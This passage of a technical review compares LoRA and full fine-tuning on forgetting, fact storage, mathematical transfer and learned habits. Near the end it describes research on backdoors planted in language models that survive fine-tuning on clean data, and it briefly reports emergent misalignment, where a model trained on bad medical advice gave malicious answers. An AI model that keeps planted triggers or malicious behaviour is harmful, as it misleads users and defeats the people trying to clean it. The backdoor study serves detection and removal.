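VeRA and SVF, like TinyLoRA, train very few parameters. All three forgot little but also learned little, so their results illustrate less training rather than a better trade-off. In a single run, direct training learned less and forgot less than plain LoRA, the opposite of the usual pattern. Rewarding a more even spread of singular values improved both learning and retention. It made the update use more directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using fewer directions protects a model from forgetting.

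Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They study a linear classifier whose new examples have almost nothing in common with its old ones. Training includes a penalty λ on the size of A and B, much like weight decay. If the new examples come from K existing classes, with n examples of each, the best adapter is exactly zero once λ reaches 1/(K√n), so the model neither learns nor forgets anything. This threshold is 0.01 for 10 classes with 100 new examples each. As λ decreases, the classifier separates the new examples more clearly and the old ones less clearly. The rank must be at least K, but raising it further doesn't affect this trade-off, so the protection comes from the penalty. As in Jang and colleagues' generalisation bound, a full update under the equivalent penalty should get the same protection.

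### Training on one task after another

A company may fine-tune the same model repeatedly as new tasks arrive, so damage can accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Before testing the model on an old task, they retrained the small output layer for that task, so that the test measured the state of the rest of the model.

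Both methods did equally well on the first task. As training went on, LoRA's performance on earlier tasks fell much faster than full fine-tuning's at every LoRA rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the intruder dimensions that each new adapter left behind. LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning in their single-task experiments, but that advantage did not carry over to a sequence of tasks.

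*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite result. Pandey trained BERT-base, another older language model, on four classification tasks in sequence and repeated the experiment five times. LoRA used rank 8 on the query and value matrices. Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on each of the first three tasks from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence.

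| Method | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 points | 64.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.6 points | 59.5% |

LoRA forgot almost nothing, but its final average accuracy was still 5 points lower than that of full fine-tuning (59.5% against 64.5%). Adding the forgetting back gives an estimate of how accurate each method was on each task just after training on it. The three earlier tasks make up three quarters of the average, so this accuracy averaged about 64.5 + 0.75 × 19.9 = 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 59.5 + 0.75 × 0.6, or about 60%, for LoRA.

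That is very low for these tasks. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on average on their standard validation sets, so the LoRA models may have learned almost nothing they could forget. A likely cause is the learning rate of 0.00002 used for both methods, which is ordinary for full fine-tuning of BERT but far too low for LoRA in most comparisons. A repeat with RoBERTa-base gave nearly the same final accuracies, 64.8% and 59.3%.

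Pandey also froze different shares of the model and found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. Training only the final classifier had a similar effect to LoRA. Pandey concludes that freezing the original weights matters more than low rank. This is plausible, but a model that barely trains would produce the same pattern. Elastic weight consolidation, which trains the whole model but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, gave a better final result than either method. With its strongest penalty, the model lost 15.5 points to forgetting but still finished at 67.0%, because it had initially learned the tasks well.

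Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them into the same weights. Training a new adapter then cannot damage an old one, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Full fine-tuning provides the same protection only if the operator stores a complete copy of the model for every task. With separate adapters, however, the operator has to know which one each request needs, and what the model learns in one task does not help it with the next.

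## Experiments on teaching facts, skills and behaviour

Keeping a separate adapter for each task helps only if an adapter can store what the task requires, which seems to depend on the kind of content. A very small adapter can teach a model a new behaviour, such as always answering in German. It can also store thousands of new facts, though the model often forgets old ones. The evidence on skills is harder to interpret, because a model may score badly after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to low rank.

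### How many facts a small adapter can hold

An early paper, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh et al., 2024), argued that instruction tuning adds neither knowledge nor skills. It claimed that LoRA teaches a model only how to begin its answers and which stylistic words to use, while full fine-tuning damages what the model already knew. But its experiments used open instruction datasets, which were not designed to teach particular facts. A more direct test is to train a model on facts it has been shown not to know.

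Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct new facts. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and asked the model each one several times with different examples in the prompt. The model always answered 2,732 correctly, sometimes answered 3,931 correctly, and never got the other 14,373 right. They then trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices for ten epochs, using up to 3,000 of the facts the model never got right. In some runs they added paraphrases of each new question, or facts the model already knew.

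| New facts | Recalled, trained alone | With 10 paraphrases each | With 10 known facts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 99% | 48% |

LoRA stored 3,000 facts even at rank 1, the lowest possible, so Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for LoRA in general. But the test reused the training questions, so it measured recall and not whether the model could use the facts in other ways.

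Lack of storage is unlikely to explain the drop to 48%. A rank-1 adapter on these matrices has about 1.8 million parameters. At 2 bits each, that allows more than 1,000 bits per fact, far more than a short answer needs. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the drop to slower learning, since the new facts made up only one eleventh of the training examples.

Learning new facts also made the model lose old ones. After training on 500 new facts with one known fact beside each, the model never gave the right answer to 802 of the 2,732 questions (29%) that it had always answered correctly before. With ten known facts beside each new one, the number rose to 1,134. Most of the lost facts were of the same general type as the new ones, and in nearly a quarter of cases the model gave an answer that it had just learned for another question. Very small training sets could make the model overuse one answer.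 After learning ten facts, it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times.

Pletenev and colleagues did not run full fine-tuning on the same facts, so their results cannot show whether low rank reduced or increased this damage.

### Facts taught by LoRA and by full fine-tuning

Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, compared full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B with QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights. They took real map data from 14 small cities and replaced every name with an invented code so that the model could not already know the answers. They trained on 1,938 examples covering facts such as which road is nearest to a given place, and repeated each run five times. The test asked for the same facts in new wording, and before fine-tuning the model did no better than chance.

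For each run, the table uses the checkpoint that scored closest to 95% on the new facts. "Earlier abilities" is the average score on five unrelated tests, as a share of the original model's score.

| Method | New facts | Earlier abilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
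| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Full fine-tuning learned the fewest facts, the reverse of the usual result. Low rank cannot explain this, because full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can. The cause must be how the models were trained, and an obvious possibility is that the learning rate was too low for full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differed in optimisation as well as in compression.

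They interpret the rest of the table as a trade-off that rank controls, with higher ranks learning more and forgetting more. But rank 64 did much more damage even for the same amount of learning. At checkpoints with about 80% on the new facts, rank 8 had kept 97.5% of the earlier abilities, rank 16 had kept 94.3% and rank 64 only 36.7%. High rank does not seem harmful in itself, since full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit, kept almost all of the earlier abilities. The high-rank adapters had also made larger changes to the weights and to the model's answers, so overly large steps could explain the damage. Compression did not cause the pattern, since ordinary LoRA on a smaller model gave a similar one. Going from rank 8 to rank 32 raised the smaller model's score on the new facts from 76% to 86% and lowered its average on the old tests from 57.0% to 40.2%.

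The gap nearly disappeared when researchers tuned both methods. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a history book and tested it with multiple-choice questions. At their best settings, LoRA scored 29.4% and full fine-tuning 30.4%, although full fine-tuning's HellaSwag score fell more. The paper's modified adapter reached 39.2%, so neither standard method had learned everything it could from the book.

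LoRA does not always protect old knowledge either. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), both methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer about 27% of the medical exam questions it had been getting wrong. After full fine-tuning, the model missed 46.5% of the questions it had been getting right, and after LoRA it missed 50.4%. The two methods also had similar results on three other sets of questions.

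### How the form of the training data affects recall

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what limits an adapter's memory, using ranks from 2 to 1024 on two models with 8 billion weights each. One test taught the models an invented phone book, and another taught them statements that contradict what the models had already learned, such as that Paris is in Italy. Recall improved with rank. At any fixed rank, it fell once the list became long enough, and at low ranks this happened with shorter lists.

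Limited adapter capacity can't fully explain this result, because the lists were too short. The longest in this test had 20,000 tokens, which would contain about 340,000 bits even if every token were chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000. A rank-2 adapter on only the query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 850,000 parameters, enough to store some 1.7 million bits. The low-rank adapters probably stopped learning well before they reached their capacity, at least with the training that Back and colleagues gave them.

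The form of the training data mattered a great deal. Back and colleagues trained adapters on recent research papers and used a language model to grade answers to questions about the papers. With Llama-3.1-8B, training on the original text gave an average grade of 3.2. Training on questions and answers about the same papers gave 5.9, with only about 50% more text. Adding summaries and rewritten versions raised the grade to 6.8.

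Training an adapter on a text still worked much less well than putting the text in the prompt. On QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32% without the passage, 42% after training an adapter on it and 70% with the passage in the prompt. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it shows a limit of the adapters Back and colleagues trained, and perhaps of fine-tuning on facts more generally.

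### Whether the two methods teach the same mathematics

Zheng and colleagues saw a gap between ranks for facts, but not when they trained the same model on about 94,000 worked mathematics solutions. Full fine-tuning averaged 42.5% on six mathematics tests, rank 16 averaged 42.6% and rank 32 averaged 42.0%. All three lost only about 2 points on the unrelated tests. The researchers suggest that the training mostly reinforced methods already covered in pretraining, whereas the coded map facts were entirely new.

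Two models could each solve 42% of the problems even if they had learned quite different things from the two methods. Testing how the training carries over to other kinds of problem is one way to look for such differences.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, designed such a test. They built 2,000 problems from two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), and two methods of solution:

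- Invariant reasoning looks for something that never changes. If every move turns over exactly two coins, the number of heads stays odd or stays even, so some arrangements are impossible to reach.
- Double counting counts the same thing in two ways. If each of 10 people shakes hands with 3 others, adding up everyone's handshakes gives 30, but this counts each one twice, so there were 15.

Combining topics and methods gives four groups of 500 problems each. Goudarzi and colleagues trained a model on 450 problems from one group and tested it on the others. For each test group, they compared training on the same method but a different topic with training on the same topic but a different method. Every group served as the same-method training set for one test group and the same-topic training set for another, so a group with unusually good examples could not by itself produce an overall difference.

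With rank-16 LoRA, sharing the method helped more in all 20 combinations of model and test group, by an average of 10.8 points. The result also held in another experiment, which used number theory and geometry. The researchers then repeated the main experiment with full fine-tuning, using one random seed and one learning rate. The table compares the full fine-tuning results with the LoRA runs that used the same seed, showing the change from the untrained model in percentage points.

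| Model | Same method: LoRA | Same method: full | Same topic: LoRA | Same topic: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +10.2 | +11.0 | −6.3 | −8.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +17.7 | +19.8 | +7.3 | +7.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +11.9 | +8.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | +14.9 | +7.5 | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.7 | +0.4 | +2.6 | −0.1 |

For Qwen and DeepSeek, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results, even in how much the wrong kind of example harmed Qwen. This is better evidence that the two methods learn similarly than a single matching score would be. Llama gained only half as much from full fine-tuning as from LoRA, and full fine-tuning did not converge for Mistral. Excluding Mistral, the average advantage of sharing the method was 11.1 points with full fine-tuning and 12.0 with LoRA, but these averages hide the difference in Llama's gains.

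The smaller gains for Llama and Mistral probably result from how the models were trained, since each run had only about 87 steps and Goudarzi and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each model. Some advantages in individual test groups were also tiny. With full fine-tuning, Gemma's advantage was 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500, in two of the four groups.

Part of each gain may have come from learning how to present an answer. Before training, Llama solved at most 2.2% of any group, and Goudarzi and colleagues warn that such low scores can reflect the prompt or the way a program extracts the answer. Both kinds of training would teach the format, so the difference between them is better evidence that the model learned something about the method. The researchers scored only final answers and did not check whether models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning solved the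 same problems or used the same steps. The evidence suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning can teach similar mathematics, at least from a few hundred examples.

### Habits need very little capacity

Changing how a model behaves seems easier than teaching it facts or skills. The first model in the experiments on DBpedia facts originally declined to answer in about 15% of cases, saying that it could not find or verify the information. The number of refusals fell from 3,189 to 758 after a rank-1 adapter had learned a single new fact, and to zero after it had learned ten. Every training example contained a confident answer, though the model was not deliberately trained to stop refusing.

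Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, investigated where such habits arise. As a model processes a prompt, its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which are stored in a cache and used to generate later tokens. They had the original model generate answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. If the original model shows the new habit with the swapped cache, the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt is enough to produce it.

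In these experiments, three models were trained on 12 tasks, mostly with rank-32 adapters. Habits such as answering in German, refusing every request or writing only in lower case generally passed to the original model through the fine-tuned model's cache. At the usual learning rate, most of these habits also vanished when the fine-tuned model had to use the original model's cache. Two skills, extracting records from text and converting sentences into a formal notation, did not pass through the cache at all, and a third, converting spelling to pronunciation, did so only partly. These skills depended mainly on the changed weights while the model was writing.

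A habit may therefore work somewhat like an instruction that the fine-tuned model adds when it processes the prompt. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, including those that mark where the answer begins. This partly supports Ghosh and colleagues' observation that LoRA often changes how answers start, but only for this kind of content.

Very low ranks were enough to produce the habit of answering in German. The original Qwen2.5-7B answered in German 68 to 70% of the time when given the cache from a rank-1 adapter, compared with 94 to 99% with caches from adapters of rank 16 and above.

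The same training could also produce "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly more widely. After Qwen2.5 was trained at rank 32 on bad medical advice, a language-model judge rated 7.2% of its test answers as clearly malicious, compared with none before training. Full fine-tuning on tasks of this kind gave rates of 5 to 8%, so the low-rank restriction offered no obvious protection.

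Loos and Eberle also found that an apparent difference between the methods can come from the learning rate. They measured how often Qwen2.5 still answered in German when it had to use the original model's cache. With LoRA, it did so 0% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 64% at 0.0001. With full fine-tuning, the rate was already about 61% at 0.00001. When they multiplied the learning rates for full fine-tuning by 7.7, its curve nearly matched LoRA's. Comparing the methods only at 0.00001 would have suggested that they store the habit in different places.

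The factor of about eight is close to the ratio of ten that Thinking Machines found between the best learning rates. But Loos and Eberle fitted it to one habit in one model, and it would probably change with the adapter's scaling factor. The match also failed at the highest rates, where the fully fine-tuned model still answered in German but its cache carried much less of the habit.

### Why LoRA can leave a planted behaviour in place

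LoRA's tendency to preserve what a model already does is a disadvantage when that behaviour is unwanted. Someone who releases a model can plant a backdoor that makes it give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the text. The model otherwise behaves normally, so a user may download it and fine-tune it on clean data without noticing the backdoor.

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) tested whether such fine-tuning removes the planted behaviour. They used three models, two kinds of trigger and three small classification tasks. The table gives the share of triggered texts that still produced the planted answer, averaged over the six combinations of model and trigger.

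| Task | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 36% | 98% |
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 55% | 96% |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 99.6% | 100% |

LoRA left the behaviour almost intact in every case. Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove it either. It weakened the behaviour on the sentiment tasks, though the results ranged from 9% to nearly 100%, and it failed every time on CoLA.

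Clean training data contain no triggers, so fine-tuning on them does not directly penalise the planted answer and weakens the behaviour only as a side effect of other changes. Suppose a trigger puts the wrong label 20 points ahead of the correct one inside the model. If fine-tuning strengthens the correct label by 2 points, the wrong label still leads by 18. A larger update might add 25 points and reverse the result.

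Luong and Chen make this precise for a single weight matrix that turns an input into scores for each label. With their assumptions, the correct label wins on a triggered input if the multiplier s on the adapter's product BA satisfies

s > (ρ_planted / ρ_correct) × (σ_original / σ_adapter)

Here σ_original and σ_adapter are the largest singular values of the original matrix and of BA. ρ_planted measures how strongly the original matrix favours the wrong label when the trigger is present. ρ_correct measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct label, after accounting for the trigger's effect on the adapter. A weak or badly directed adapter therefore needs a larger multiplier.

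In their models, the adapters' largest singular values were far below those of the original weights. One reason is that the models needed little training to do the clean task. In the two cases reported, the planted versions of BERT already classified 76 to 86% of clean texts correctly before fine-tuning.

When Luong and Chen increased the multiplier after training, the planted behaviour eventually disappeared, but very large multipliers also reduced accuracy on clean text. They then used a training method that forced adapters to make stronger changes in directions the original weights used less. On SST-2 with BERT, this cut the rate of planted answers for one trigger from 99.7% to 7.5%. The update still had low rank, so low rank alone had not prevented removal. The experiments covered only classification and do not show how much a higher learning rate would have helped ordinary LoRA.

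Fine-tuning a model on clean data with a small adapter may therefore not remove unwanted behaviour that an earlier developer trained into it. The weak update that helps the model keep its useful abilities can also preserve that behaviour.

### What a failed fine-tuning run can show

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it could do something it does not do when asked. If the model still fails a mathematics or programming test after training with a small adapter, that is only weak evidence that it cannot learn the task, unless they have ruled out problems with the training.

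In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow procedures with many steps and branches, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 200 simulated conversations for each method. On travel booking with a 3-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 out of 5 for carrying out the task. LoRA scored 2.50 at rank 16, 2.54 at rank 32, 2.44 at rank 64 and 2.10 at rank 128. Larger models also did worse with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on two other procedures. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to a basic limit of low-rank updates.

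The gap is large, and it had the same direction when GPT-4.1 graded the conversations, though on travel booking at rank 32 it shrank from 1.57 points to 0.68. But a shortage of rank does not explain why scores fell at higher ranks. Every adapter used the same learning rate, 0.0002, with alpha set to twice the rank. By Chen and colleagues' rule, a rank-128 adapter with this alpha needs a learning rate just over a third of a rank-16 adapter's, so too high a rate could have caused the decline.

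The choice of checkpoint could matter too. Dennis and colleagues chose the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen conversations. For the LoRA models in the travel test, they report 20 epochs of training but don't state which checkpoint they graded. The rank-32 adapter's loss was lowest after three epochs, at 0.81 compared with 0.89 for full fine-tuning, and then rose. They reasonably take the lower loss as evidence that LoRA had trained enough, but they may still have graded an overtrained model.

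They also found that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43 to 51% of the squared size of full fine-tuning's update, and concluded that no learning rate could make LoRA match full fine-tuning. This would follow only if full fine-tuning's update were the only good solution, but the analyses of changed weights showed that much of a high-rank update can be unnecessary.

Before concluding that a model cannot learn a task, a tester would need to exclude at least these explanations:

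- The rank is too low. The tester should raise it until the score stops improving. In the map experiment, going from rank 8 to rank 16 raised the best score on new facts from 79% to 93%.
- The learning rate is wrong for that rank and alpha. In more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, He and colleagues found LoRA and its modified versions more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. The search should include rates on both sides of the best one.
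- The data are too few or of the wrong kind. *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that LoRA needed more training tasks than full fine-tuning before it could generalise to new ones, and that it was unstable with few tasks. The examples must also teach the right method. In Goudarzi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen became worse at probability problems after training on other probability problems that used a different method.
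- The adapter covers the wrong layers. Adapters on attention alone often do worse. Back and colleagues generally stored facts best with adapters on the MLP and on early layers.
- The tester stopped too early or too late, or the model gives correct answers in a form that the test does not accept. Testing several checkpoints and reading some of the failed answers would reveal these problems.

When LoRA fails to teach a model a task, full fine-tuning on the same data, with its own search over learning rates, helps to show why. If full fine-tuning succeeds, the model can learn the task, and the problem is the adapter or its settings. If it also fails, the model may be unable to learn the task from those examples, though better data or a different kind of training might still work.
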